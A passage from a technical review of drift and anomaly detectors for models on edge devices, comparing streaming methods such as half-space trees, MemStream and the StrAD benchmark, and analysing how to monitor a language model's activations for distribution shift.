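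*Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* (Luys and Verbeke, 2025) criticises the Keio detector for its long delay and for measuring distances between raw inputs, because those distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Its proposed detector uses an encoder to reduce each input to two numbers, and stores the mean and variance of each number for every class. It flags an input that lies further from its class mean than the variance, and declares drift when the share of flagged inputs among the last N is too high.

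The detector caught all three speed changes in vibration data from a motor, after 2.7 observations on average, with no false alarms. These results are less impressive because Luys and Verbeke tuned the detector on the same dataset. In one of the two best settings, a single flagged input among the last ten was enough for an alarm, so the rule did not provide its intended protection against outliers.

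### When the predicted labels are wrong

The running centroids depend on the classifier's predictions, which are least reliable when drift occurs. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for sound apples and 10 for bruised ones, and the classifier separates them at 5. Haze then lowers the average for bruised apples to 4, and the classifier grades nearly all of them as sound.

If 20% of the apples are bruised, the running centroid for sound apples moves towards 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The centroid for bruised apples receives no new inputs and stays at 10. The drift rate therefore never exceeds 0.8, although the bruised apples have moved by 6. With correct labels, the drift rate would approach 6.

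Wrong labels can also move the running centroids away from the trained ones when the data has not changed. This happens if the engineer computes the trained centroids from correct labels but the classifier has always mislabeled some apples. Retraining can then make the errors permanent, because its last step trains each autoencoder on the samples the classifier assigns to it. Someone who controls the inputs could exploit this by moving a centroid in small steps.

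Another problem with the published pseudocode is that it predicts a class only while no window is open, so every input in a window would be assigned the class of the input that opened it. This is probably an error in the pseudocode, because the accompanying text describes a separate prediction for each input.

### Drift in a model that somebody else runs

Many Internet of Things companies rent a model instead of training one. The provider may update it at any time, and the customer sees only the inputs and predictions. In *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (August 2026), Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues try to detect when such a model loses accuracy, without using labels.

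Their method compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a baseline *b* with those of a recent window *w*, using the Fréchet distance:

F = ‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_bΣ_w)).

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the lamp example, F is 8 for the unstable voltage and 4 for the loose connection, while comparing the centroids detects neither.

The method then weights the changes by their likely effect on the predictions. A small decision tree learns to imitate the rented model and matches its predictions about 95% of the time. The software slightly changes one feature at a time and records how much the tree's output changes. A large shift in an influential feature counts as real drift, while a shift in an unimportant one counts as "pseudo drift" that the customer can ignore.

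The paper gives two versions of this weighting. Its main formula computes F separately for each feature and weights the results, but this ignores the correlations between features, and the loose connection scores zero. Its pseudocode computes a single F for all features and multiplies it by the sum of the weights. This keeps the correlations, but the weight is the same whichever feature has shifted.

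Kanneganti and colleagues added artificial drift to five public datasets, including activity sensors, electricity prices and weather records. Their method classified 88% to 91% of the test chunks correctly, while the best competitor on each dataset reached 68% to 77%. It found 69% to 75% of the chunks with real drift, and a version that adapts its monitoring window found 73% to 94%.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because 40% of the decision tree's training data came from the same kinds of artificial drift. The experiment also counted a chunk as real drift if more than half of its samples came from an altered part of the stream, whether or not the model made more mistakes on them. The figures therefore measure how well the method recognises artificial changes. The method cannot detect every loss of accuracy, because the apple plants with different definitions of a bruise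 would produce identical scores.

The experiments ran on a Core i7 computer with 16 GB of memory, and the design places the decision tree in the cloud and the data in a central database, so this is not a local monitor. However, a covariance matrix for the 52 activity sensor channels takes up only 5.5 kB, so the scoring step might well fit on a Pico, though nobody has tested it there.

### Results from real chips and from larger computers

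Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, did measure their detector on a microcontroller board, the NUCLEO-F401RE. It listens to machines. A reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed weights, turns each recording into a vector *x*, and the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

*x*ᵀΛ*x*,

where Λ is the inverse of a regularised matrix that describes how the vectors from normal recordings vary together. If the two halves of the apple image normally had a correlation of 0.9, this score would be about 1 for the input (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). It would detect the loose connection from a single image.

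On recordings of toy cars, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.869, just above the benchmark's target of 0.85. It was 6.9 times faster than the benchmark's autoencoder on identical inputs, and 75.9 times faster with simpler preprocessing. Angioli and colleagues trained it on another computer. It detects anomalies in individual recordings, so to detect drift, an engineer would have to feed its scores into something like a CUSUM.

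Other papers make claims about small devices without testing on one. *Self-organizing Architecture of Receptron Units* (2026) estimates that its classifier would need less than 4 kB, based on how the algorithm maps onto common chips. The classifier also continually adjusts to sensor drift, which could hide a clouding lens from the technician. In *EdgeFD*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) detect drift from a window of confidence scores and call their system edge-friendly, but they tested it on a desktop graphics card.

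| Detector | Hardware in the tests | Memory | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and Matsutani | Raspberry Pi Pico | 69 kB (measured on a Pi 4) | 160 ms |
| Angioli and colleagues | NUCLEO-F401RE | 24 kB for the model | 0.32 ms |
| Luys and Verbeke | Laptop | 224 kB | 23 times faster than a rival method |
| Kanneganti and colleagues | Core i7 computer | 16 GB available | – |
| *Self-organizing Architecture of Receptron Units* | None (estimate) | under 4 kB | – |

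The 500-fold difference between the two microcontrollers is weak evidence about the algorithms, because the tasks differ and the Pico's processor does floating-point arithmetic in software. Angioli and colleagues estimate the energy at 24 microjoules per input from the chip's datasheet. The Keio papers do not measure energy.

Tests on the smallest chips are rare. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on small devices, found only one study of concept drift on processors without floating-point hardware. The survey lists a typical power draw of 10 to 50 milliwatts for boards with such processors, and 300 to 500 milliwatts for a drift study on a larger chip. Training on the device is also uncommon, though *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse* (2026) describes a detector that learns its centroids entirely on a microcontroller and can pass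 them to other devices.

Some recent work again computes scores from the model's own behaviour, which avoids storing inputs or centroids for each class. *QUTE* (2024) uses a fogged camera lens as an example of the damage it aims to detect. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) predicts each layer's activations from those of earlier layers and treats a poor prediction as a warning. It is typically 40% to 60% smaller than ensembles of models or outputs, and detects failures with an AUROC of about 0.9.

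Detecting a drop in accuracy over a stream seems to be harder. *TCUQ* (2025) combines low confidence with inconsistency between successive outputs. On artificially corrupted data, its average precision across alarm thresholds was 0.66 for digits and 0.63 for speech commands, where 1 is perfect. The best competing method reached 0.63 and 0.58.

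## Ten streaming anomaly detectors on real sensor data

Most of the detectors described so far look for a lasting change. Another large family of one-pass detectors scores how unusual each observation is and keeps updating its baseline to follow any drift. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of these self-updating detectors with 19 others that learn from an initial batch and then stay frozen. On average, the frozen detectors were clearly more accurate, partly because of what the self-updating detectors store and how quickly they replace it.

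### Half-space trees

A half-space tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and counts how many recent observations fall into each. Tan, Ting and Liu (2011), in *Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data*, build the tree before any data arrive. The program picks a random feature, cuts its range in the middle, and repeats this on both halves until every branch reaches a set depth. The cuts never change afterwards. Each box has a reference count *r* from the last complete window of observations and a running count *l* for the current window. For each new observation, the detector does the following:

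1. It follows the cuts downwards until it reaches the maximum depth or a box whose *r* is at most 10% of the window size.
2. It computes the score *r* × 2^*k*, where *k* is the depth of that box. A low score means an unusual observation.
3. It adds 1 to *l* in every box on the observation's path, all the way to the maximum depth.
4. At the end of the window, it copies *l* into *r* and resets *l* to zero.

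Suppose the apple camera measures the brightness and sharpness of each image, and a tree of depth 3 uses windows of 200 images. Haze then lowers the sharpness but not the brightness. These are the counts in some of the boxes:

| Box | Depth | *r* after 200 clean images | *r* after 200 hazy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Bright | 1 | 160 | 160 |
| Bright and sharp | 2 | 150 | 10 |
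| Bright and blurred | 2 | 10 | 150 |
| Moderately bright and sharp | 3 | 120 | 8 |
| Moderately bright and blurred | 3 | 8 | 120 |

If images were spread evenly over all the boxes, every score would be 200. After the clean window, a moderately bright, sharp image reaches the maximum depth and scores 120 × 2³ = 960. The first hazy image stops at depth 2, because its box holds only 10 images, and scores 10 × 2² = 40. This low score makes it stand out, but the image also adds 1 to *l* in its boxes. After 200 hazy images, the tree copies the new counts into *r*. A hazy image now scores 960 and a sharp one 40.

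At one image per second, the detector treats a changed lens as normal after less than three and a half minutes. Dust that takes months to build up would never produce a low score. A half-space tree can detect a leaf on the lens, but to detect drift the device would have to record the low scores that briefly follow a sudden change.

The full detector adds up the scores of 25 trees of depth 15, each with a randomly shifted range, for a total of 1.6 million boxes. Even one-byte counters would take up 3.3 MB, about 12 times the memory of the Raspberry Pi Pico. With a depth of 10, they would need only 102 kB. In the published version, each box also stores its upper and lower limits for every feature. With 128 features and a depth of 15, these limits would take up 1.7 GB, though a device could recompute them on the way down the tree.

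Tan and colleagues tested whether updating helped by running the same trees with and without it. The frozen trees learned only from the first 250 observations. On a stream of email traffic followed by web traffic, the updated trees reached an AUROC of 0.996 and the frozen ones 0.387, which is worse than guessing. Updating made no difference on two datasets with little or no drift. The email and web stream is an extreme case, because the researchers joined two datasets end to end and the frozen trees were not trained on any web traffic.

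A variant in *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) discards old data more slowly. It adds each window's counts to the existing ones and gradually lowers the counts of boxes that contain no recent observations. However, it scores observations only at the end of each window.

### Robust random cut forest

Unlike half-space trees, which store only counts, a robust random cut forest stores a sample of the observations and builds random trees over them. In *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection on Streams*, Guha, Mishra and colleagues (2016) build each tree by picking a feature with probability proportional to its range in the sample, then cutting at a random point within that range. They repeat this on both sides of the cut until every observation is alone.

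Features that barely vary therefore receive few cuts, which helps when most features are irrelevant. The drawback is that the method depends on the features' units. A length in millimetres has a range a thousand times larger than the same length in metres and would get a thousand times as much weight, so an engineer should rescale the features first.

To delete an observation, the program removes its leaf and the cut just above it, and the neighbouring branch moves up one level. To insert one, it draws a random cut through the range enlarged to include the new observation. If the cut separates the new observation from all the others, the observation becomes a new branch there. Otherwise the program keeps the old cut and tries again one level down. Guha and colleagues proved that both operations produce any given tree with the same probability as building from scratch on the new sample. The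 device can therefore keep replacing observations without rebuilding the forest.

The score measures how much simpler the tree would become without the observation. Suppose a sample has 254 images of apples and one image of a leaf, and the first cut separates the leaf. Deleting the leaf would move all 254 other images up one level, so its score is 254. If the camera took two nearly identical pictures of the leaf, deleting one would move only the other up, and the score would fall to 1. Guha and colleagues therefore also consider deleting groups that contain the observation. They divide the total number of levels the remaining images move up by the size of the group, and use the largest result. Deleting both leaf pictures moves 254 images up one level, so each picture scores 254/2 = 127.

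The sampling rule determines how fast the baseline changes, and the engineer can choose it separately from the trees. A sliding sample of the last 256 images contains only hazy ones after about four minutes of haze. A uniform sample of the whole stream changes much more slowly. If 10,000 hazy images follow a million clean ones, only two or three of the 256 stored images are hazy, so haze still looks unusual.

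Memory is a problem on small devices. With 128 four-byte features, 256 stored images take up 131 kB. To insert new observations quickly, each tree also stores the range of every feature at every cut, which adds 261 kB per tree.

### LODA and xStream

LODA and xStream use random projections to reduce the number of features. A random projection multiplies each feature by a random weight and adds up the results, which gives one number per observation. LODA (Pevný, 2016) makes a histogram of recent values for each projection. An observation's score is the average of −ln(*q*) across the projections, where *q* is the share of recent observations in the same bin. The value of −ln(*q*) is 1.6 for a bin with 20% of the observations and 5.5 for a bin with one observation out of 256.

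Each projection uses only a few features, about 11 out of 128. If a sensor fails, the detector can leave out the projections that use it. Comparing the projections with and without a given feature can also help a technician see which feature caused a high score. By default, the CapyMOA software library uses 100 projections and a window of 256 observations. With 20 bins per histogram and two windows, all of this fits in about 14 kB.

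A histogram of one projection cannot represent combinations of projections. *xStream* (Manzoor, Lamba and Akoglu, 2018) addresses this with half-space chains. A chain resembles a half-space tree, except that all boxes at the same depth are cut in the same direction. The chain computes *r* × 2^*k* at every depth and keeps the lowest value. In the apple example, the first hazy image would have values of 160 × 2 = 320, 10 × 4 = 40 and 8 × 8 = 64, so its score would be 40. xStream averages these scores over many chains and, like half-space trees, replaces the counts after each window.

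A chain stores its box counts in a count-min sketch, a small set of tables in which several boxes may share a cell. Sharing can make a count too high but never too low, so some anomalies look more normal than they are. A chain's memory grows in proportion to its depth, whereas a half-space tree's memory doubles with each level.

xStream also computes the projection weights from the names of the features, so a new feature can appear in the middle of the stream. On a stream of 2.4 million web links with 3.2 million features, its average precision was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the window. Half-space trees reached 0.33 to 0.34, and with the longest window they ran out of memory on a server with 1 TB. The program was probably at fault for that, since the trees themselves do not grow with the window.

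Manzoor and colleagues' example configuration for xStream needs 160 MB of memory. About half of this is a cache for observations whose values may change later. The apple camera would not need this cache, but the rest is still about 300 times the Pico's memory.

*Online Isolation Forest* (2024) also stores counts but adapts the boxes to the data. When enough observations fall into a box, the program splits it, so regions with more observations have smaller boxes. It merges boxes again as it removes old observations. Parrino and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

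### MemStream

Unlike the other detectors, *MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2022) is designed to keep anomalies out of its baseline. An autoencoder is first trained on a small amount of normal data. Half of this network, the encoder, then turns each observation into a list of numbers called an encoding. A memory holds the encodings of *N* normal observations, and the anomaly score is the distance from the new encoding to its nearest neighbours in the memory. The new encoding replaces the oldest one only if the score is below a threshold β.

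Suppose β is 1. If a sudden smear on the lens moves every image to a distance of 3 from the stored encodings, the memory admits none of them and the scores stay high until somebody cleans the lens, as they should in a drift detector. But if haze builds up slowly, each image may be only 0.4 from its nearest neighbour. The memory then admits it, and after *N* admissions it holds no clean images. An attacker could also shift the baseline in small steps like these.

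MemStream's threshold, β, is hard to set. On a set of network traffic records, MemStream reached an AUROC of 0.980 with β = 1. With β at 0.1 or lower, almost no new encodings entered the memory, and the AUROC was 0.938, the same as with a memory that never changes. The best memory size also varies. On the same records, 256 encodings gave the best result and 1,024 lowered the AUROC to 0.811, but on a version without duplicates, the AUROC kept rising up to 16,384 encodings.

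Bhatia and colleagues derive an upper limit for *N* from the speed of the drift. If the observations have *d* features with a standard deviation of σ, and their mean moves by at least α per observation, *N* should stay below roughly 2σ√*d*/α. With 100 features, σ = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 2,000. A larger memory would contain observations from an outdated distribution, and an anomaly could resemble one of them. This rule assumes that the drift is harmless and that the baseline should follow it.

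Bhatia and colleagues, who invented MemStream, compared it with 11 other detectors on 12 datasets, and it had the highest AUROC on 9 of them. They tuned MemStream's memory size and threshold separately for each dataset but ran the other detectors with the settings from those detectors' original papers. The results for LODA also look suspicious, because its AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.506 on all 11 datasets it could process, which is no better than guessing. One of these datasets consists of radar signals from the ionosphere. Manzoor and colleagues tested LODA on a version of it in which 7% of the observations were anomalies and measured an average precision of 0.64, far above the 0.07 expected from guessing. The software or its settings probably caused the difference.

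### The StrAD benchmark

Parrino and colleagues' benchmark, StrAD, is more independent because they did not invent any of the ten self-updating detectors. It uses 200 recordings from 17 datasets, including heart signals, spacecraft telemetry, industrial sensors, server measurements and credit card transactions. Each recording has several features and labeled anomalies. They tuned the self-updating detectors on 20 recordings and used the other 180 for evaluation.

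The table describes the ten self-updating detectors. The sizes are those that worked best in the tuning.

| Detector | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space trees | Counts in fixed random boxes | Windows of 200 observations |
| LODA | Histograms of random projections | – |
| xStream | Shared counters for boxes of projections | Windows of 256 |
| RS-Hash | Shared counters for cells of random grids | 1,000 sampled observations |
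| SDOstream | Representative observations with fading weights | 1,000 |
| Robust random cut forest | Random trees over recent observations | 512 per tree |
| MCOD | Recent observations, grouped into clusters | 1,024 |
| LEAP | Recent observations, processed in batches | 256 |
| SWKNN | Recent observations | 64 |
| MemStream | Encodings of observations that look normal | 32 |

Most of these baselines cover a very short time. On the apple camera, SWKNN would compare each image with the 40 most similar images from the past 64 seconds.

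The frozen detectors include simple methods based on nearest neighbours or histograms, and neural networks that forecast or rebuild the signal. They learn from a batch of data at the start of each recording, and this batch may contain anomalies. Parrino and colleagues call them "online" methods because they then process the incoming data in order.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged observations that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of anomalies in the data.

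Parrino and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller initial batches to find out whether the frozen detectors had simply benefited from a large one. They used the 142 recordings whose initial batch had at least 1,000 observations.

| Initial batch | Frozen detectors (average) | Self-updating detectors (average) | Advantage of frozen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.281 | 0.171 | 64% |
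| 75% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.270 | 0.184 | 47% |

The frozen detectors lost only 4% of their score when they had half the data. The gap narrowed mostly because the self-updating detectors did better with less data, for reasons that are unclear. Both groups also scored low. A detector whose alarms were correct 28% of the time at every threshold would score 0.28, so a technician would find nothing wrong after most alarms.

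SWKNN was the only self-updating detector in the top half of the ranking, and seven of the bottom ten were self-updating. The best frozen detector was a convolutional neural network (CNN) that forecasts the next readings from the previous ones. It was significantly more accurate than SWKNN.

Parrino and colleagues also ran the 19 frozen methods in a "static" mode, which gave each method the whole recording, including future data. This resembles a central server that has all the logs from one device. Neither mode was better overall, so storing the complete log brought no general gain in accuracy on these data. Isolation forest, a tree-based method, did worse when frozen because its baseline went out of date. LOF, which compares how crowded an observation's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, did better when frozen because similar anomalies in a complete recording sit close together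 and make one another look normal. A server that compares several devices might still do better, but StrAD does not test this.

### Single readings and unusual sequences

Parrino and colleagues' main explanation is that most self-updating detectors process one observation at a time, while many real anomalies are unusual sequences. Suppose a vibration sensor normally alternates between 1 and −1. If a worn bearing changes the pattern to 1, 1, −1, −1, each reading still looks normal. A half-space tree that receives one reading at a time cannot detect the fault, but a network that forecasts the next reading makes an error at every second step.

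In line with this, the researchers found no significant difference among the four best frozen and the four best self-updating detectors on recordings that contain only isolated anomalies. The detectors may still differ, but real differences are harder to detect with fewer recordings.

They also suggest that the neural networks among the frozen detectors can learn more complicated patterns than lightweight methods. The short baselines may be another cause, though the benchmark does not isolate their effect. If an anomaly lasts 600 readings, a detector that stores only the latest 64 will soon hold only anomalous readings.

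The two groups of detectors differ in their inputs and model sizes as well as in whether they update, so StrAD does not show that updating itself lowers accuracy. Only Tan and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues changed the updating alone, and both found that it helped on drifting data. However, both teams were testing detectors they had invented, and they used only a few datasets.

### Recordings that drift

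Self-updating detectors should be most useful when the data drift. To test this, Parrino and colleagues selected the 75 recordings with the strongest drift. To measure drift, they cut each recording into blocks as long as its initial batch and made a histogram of every feature in every block. They compared all pairs of blocks with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and ranked the recordings by the largest divergence in any feature.

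This procedure is best at detecting shifts in level. In a check with artificial data, a fourfold increase in noise produced a value of only about 0.3, while the selected recordings all had values of at least 0.65. The procedure also ignores changes in the relation between features, so it would not count the loose connection in the lamp example as drift.

On the drifting recordings, seven of the ten self-updating detectors lost less accuracy than about 70% of the frozen detectors did. The lead of the best four frozen detectors over the best four self-updating ones almost disappeared when the data jumped to a new level, switched back and forth between levels or wandered without a clear pattern. When the data drifted steadily in one direction, the lead was about half as large as on recordings without drift. Parrino and colleagues suggest that the neural networks recognise the shape of the signal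 even when its level has moved.

The most accurate detectors were still mostly frozen ones. The self-updating detectors' scores may have dropped less under drift partly because they started lower, since a score of 0.17 has less room to fall than one of 0.28. The drifting and non-drifting recordings also come largely from different sources, so drift is not the only difference between them. Nearly all the heart recordings, for example, are in the non-drifting group.

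### Speed

The fastest detectors were self-updating, but the fastest of all, such as SDOstream and LEAP, were not very accurate. Among the detectors that offered the best accuracy for their speed, the CNN was the slowest, averaging 770 observations per second. Parrino and colleagues consider this fast enough for heart monitors and many vibration sensors but far too slow for busy network links. Processing time varied about ten times less for the frozen detectors than for the self-updating ones, because frozen detectors never pause to update.

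The speed figures partly reflect the programming languages used. LEAP and MCOD ran in Java; SDOstream, SWKNN and xStream ran in C++; and half-space trees and robust random cut forest ran in Python, which is usually much slower. None of the tests ran on a microcontroller.

### Frozen detectors on the device

A frozen detector can run without a central monitor. The engineer can train the CNN elsewhere and copy it to the device, where it runs in one pass and needs to store only its weights and the last few readings. StrAD's results are therefore evidence against constant updating as these ten detectors do it, but not against local monitoring. Frozen detectors based on nearest neighbours are less practical because they store the whole initial batch.

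It is uncertain how well the ranking applies to deployed models. StrAD's recordings are mostly sensor readings, and none consists of a model's confidence scores or activations. StrAD scores detectors on finding labelled anomalies while the data drift, not on detecting the drift itself, and it reports neither detection delays nor an ARL. For the apple camera, a self-updating detector that adapts to the haze and still spots every leaf would do well in the benchmark while the classifier misgrades more and more apples.

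An engineer could keep a frozen baseline from going out of date by updating it occasionally, for example after a technician has checked the lens. Bhatia and colleagues tested a related idea by retraining MemStream's autoencoder at regular intervals on a stream of more than a million network records. Accuracy rose considerably with the number of retrainings, which added little time. StrAD did not test periodic retraining for any of the frozen detectors.

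## A language model watched through its internal activations

A language model computes far more numbers per input than the sensors in StrAD record. It splits a text into tokens, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. This list typically has 4,096 numbers in models with seven or eight billion weights, which run on a good laptop. A local monitor could read one layer and average its activations over the tokens of a prompt, so that each prompt gives one observation of 4,096 numbers. Single tokens would be poor observations for a statistical test because tokens in the same prompt share a topic and are far from independent.

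### What fits in memory

At four bytes per number, the mean observation takes up 16 kB. The covariance matrix, which describes how every activation varies with every other one, has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes up 67 MB. This is about 250 times the memory of the Raspberry Pi Pico, which could not run the model anyway. The model's eight billion weights take up 16 GB at two bytes each, so a device that holds them has room for the covariance matrix of one layer. Covariance matrices for 32 layers would take up 2.1 GB, which is harder to spare.

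With the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, the monitor can compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of an observation *x*:

D² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

The formula splits the deviation from the mean into uncorrelated directions, divides each part by the standard deviation in its direction, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the activations normally have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A deviation of 1 then adds 0.01 to D² in the first direction but 100 in the second. With ordinary Euclidean distance, either deviation would add 1 to the squared distance.

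Estimating Σ is harder than storing it, because the estimated matrix has an inverse only if the engineer collects more than 4,096 reference observations. Even with 8,192 observations, D² for new normal prompts is about twice as large as it should be, because the reference sample underestimates the variance in some directions. Collecting 8,192 observations takes 82 days at 100 prompts a day.

### Frequent Directions

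A sketch can replace the full matrix if most of the variation lies in a few directions. Liberty (2012), in *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching*, introduced an algorithm for this called Frequent Directions, and Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, extended the analysis. The sketch is a table with ℓ rows of 4,096 numbers, the last of them empty. With 64 rows it takes up about 1 MB. The monitor subtracts the mean from each new observation and then does the following:

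1. It writes the observation into the empty row.
2. It rotates the table so that all rows are perpendicular to one another.
3. It subtracts the squared length of the shortest row from the squared length of every row, which empties the shortest row for the next observation.

Three rows with squared lengths of 100, 20 and 5 end up with 95, 15 and 0. A direction that keeps recurring regains more squared length than it loses, while a rare one disappears.

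Each subtraction takes the same amount from all ℓ rows, so the table's total squared length shrinks ℓ times as fast as its squared length in any one direction can. The loss in any one direction therefore can't exceed the total squared length of the data divided by ℓ. Ghashami and colleagues prove a sharper version. Let A be the full table of observations, B the sketch and *u* any direction of length 1. Then

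0 ≤ ‖A*u*‖² − ‖B*u*‖² ≤ R_k / (ℓ − *k*),

where R_k is the squared length that lies outside the data's *k* strongest directions. This holds for every *k* below ℓ. They also prove that any method with this guarantee needs memory proportional to ℓ times the number of activations, so a much smaller sketch is impossible.

The guarantee is most useful when a few directions carry most of the variance. Suppose the activations have 4,096 directions with a total variance of 4,096, and 20 of them carry 99% of it. Those 20 have an average variance of 203, and the bound for a 64-row sketch allows an error of only 0.93. The other 4,076 have an average variance of 0.01, so the sketch provides no reliable information about them. If the variance were spread evenly, each direction would have a variance of 1 and the bound would allow an error of 64, which would make the sketch useless.

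The Mahalanobis distance gives most weight to deviations in the directions with the least variance, but the sketch discards those directions. An engineer could store one more number, the average variance outside the sketch, and divide the leftover part of each observation by it. *Zero-Direction Probing* (2025), a purely theoretical paper, uses only directions in which the original model's activations have no variance, so any activity there after fine-tuning is evidence that the model has changed. However, a reference sample of 1,000 prompts always leaves more than 3,000 directions without variance, and the next normal prompt may well be active in many of them.

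Frequent Directions also adds up the whole history, so a recent change gets diluted, as it does in DDM. To detect drift, the monitor would need a frozen reference sketch and a second one that it restarts regularly, which together would take about 2 MB.

### The cost of not knowing the direction

Suppose the 4,096 activations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the engineer knows their means exactly. Their mean vector then shifts by a distance of 0.5. The number of observations needed to detect the shift depends on what the engineer knows about it.

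If the engineer knows the direction of the shift, the monitor projects each observation onto that direction and averages the results. The average of *n* projections has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so a shift of 0.5 reaches three standard deviations when 0.5 = 3/√*n*, which takes 36 observations.

If the direction of the shift is unknown, the monitor can average the activation vectors from *n* observations and multiply the squared length of the average by *n*. Without a shift, the result has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 91. The shift adds 0.25*n*, which reaches three standard deviations after about 1,090 observations. At 100 prompts a day, that takes 11 days, compared with about nine hours when the direction is known. The number of observations needed grows with the square root of the number of activations, and a standard result shows that no test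 can avoid this growth if the shift may be in any direction.

The monitor has to average the activations over many prompts before it computes the squared distance D². If it computes D² for each prompt and then averages the results, the shift adds 0.25 to a score whose standard deviation is 91. Detecting the shift at three standard deviations then takes 1.18 million observations, which would take 32 years to collect. The distance of a single observation works well for finding large anomalies, since a deviation of length 20 adds 400 to D², but it barely changes under a small lasting shift.

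| Stored for the test | Memory | Shift of 0.5 | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 16 kB | along that direction | 36 |
| 100 directions, tested separately | 1.6 MB | along one of them | 71 |
| 64 directions, tested together | 1 MB | within their span | 136 |
| Running mean | 16 kB | any direction | 1,090 |
| 64 directions, tested together | 1 MB | in a random direction | 8,700 |

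The second row is for testing 100 suspected directions instead of one. Its threshold of 4.2 standard deviations keeps the overall chance of a false alarm the same as for a single test at three standard deviations, and only doubles the wait. The last row shows the risk of reducing the dimension first, as LODA and xStream do with random projections. Any fixed set of 64 directions captures, on average, only 1/64 of the squared length of a random shift.

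All these figures assume that the baseline mean is known exactly. If the engineer estimates it from 1,000 reference prompts, the shift never reaches three standard deviations in the test for any direction, however long the monitor runs. With 2,200 reference prompts, the shift reaches that threshold after about 2,100 new prompts.

### Kernel and distance tests

Many general-purpose tests compare observations in pairs. The energy distance is twice the average distance between an old and a new observation, minus the average distance between two old ones, minus the average distance between two new ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works similarly but uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that falls with distance. With suitable kernels, both quantities are zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data these tests can detect any change.

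Detecting a shift can take a lot of data in 4,096 dimensions. Two normal observations from the example above are about 90.5 apart, with a scatter of about 1. The shift of 0.5 increases the average distance between old and new observations by only 0.0014. With a single activation, the same shift would increase it by 0.07, against a scatter of 0.85. Relative to the scatter, the increase is about 60 times smaller in 4,096 dimensions, because thousands of unchanged activations contribute to every distance.

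*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains why researchers had believed otherwise. The error in estimating MMD does not depend on the dimension, but MMD itself can become so small that it is hard to detect over this error. Some earlier experiments also moved every coordinate by 1, so the total change grew with the dimension and compensated for the loss of power. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the KL divergence constant instead, for example by moving only one coordinate. In their simulations, the tests' power then fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried. They give reasons for the decline but leave a complete proof to future work.

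The KL divergence is 0.125 whether there is one activation or 4,096, so CUSUM designed for a known shift direction still needs about 74 observations at an ARL of 10,000.

Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, found a second weakness of the energy distance: when the dimension is high and the sample small, it detects only changes in the means and in the total variance. If the variance of half the activations rises from 1 to 1.5 and that of the other half falls to 0.5, the total stays at 4,096 and the test detects almost no change. Their alternative compares single activations or small groups of them, and its computing time grows linearly with the dimension.

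### A streaming detector that compares single coordinates

*High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (Ray Choudhury and Xie, 2026) also compares one coordinate at a time. It defines the distance between two values as the chance that a third value, the anchor, falls between them. This distance depends only on the order of the values, so extreme values cannot dominate and the units don't matter. The detector uses these distances to compute an energy distance for each coordinate, then averages the results.

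The streaming version keeps the last ten observations. It compares the two sides of every split that leaves at least two observations on each side, and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. It sets the scale of the noise once, from a reference sample of ten observations. The detector's memory is bounded because the window has a fixed size, which is 164 kB for 4,096 activations.

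In simulations with an intended ARL of 500, the measured ARL ranged from 486 to 543. The distribution changed after observation 50, and 7% to 12% of the runs raised a false alarm before that. The table gives the average delay in the remaining runs.

| Change | 200 coordinates | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed values all move by 1 | 42.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Heavy-tailed values double their spread | 393.7 | 387.0 | 62.8 |
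| Proportions become much more uneven | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% of normal coordinates move by 1 | 402.9 | 432.2 | 292.9 |
| Mixed normal and heavy-tailed values all move by 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A delay of 2 is the shortest that the splits normally allow. The delays of around 400 are really misses, because ten observations after the change, the window contains only new data, and the detector compares new data with new data. When 5% of the normal coordinates have moved, an alarm from then on is exactly as likely as a false alarm before the change. The detector would also miss a slow drift, because the distribution barely changes within any ten observations.

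The detector works best when many coordinates change at once. The shift of 0.5 in the earlier example produces a signal more than a thousand times smaller than the detector needs. But no detector could find that shift in ten observations, since even one given the direction in advance needs 36.

Ray Choudhury and Xie deliberately exclude changes that leave the distribution of each coordinate intact, so their detector would miss the loose lamp connection, which reversed the correlation between two halves of an image. Besides the simulations, they tested the detector on a sequence of solar images with 67,744 pixels each, where it flagged three visible events. They did not test it on a language model.

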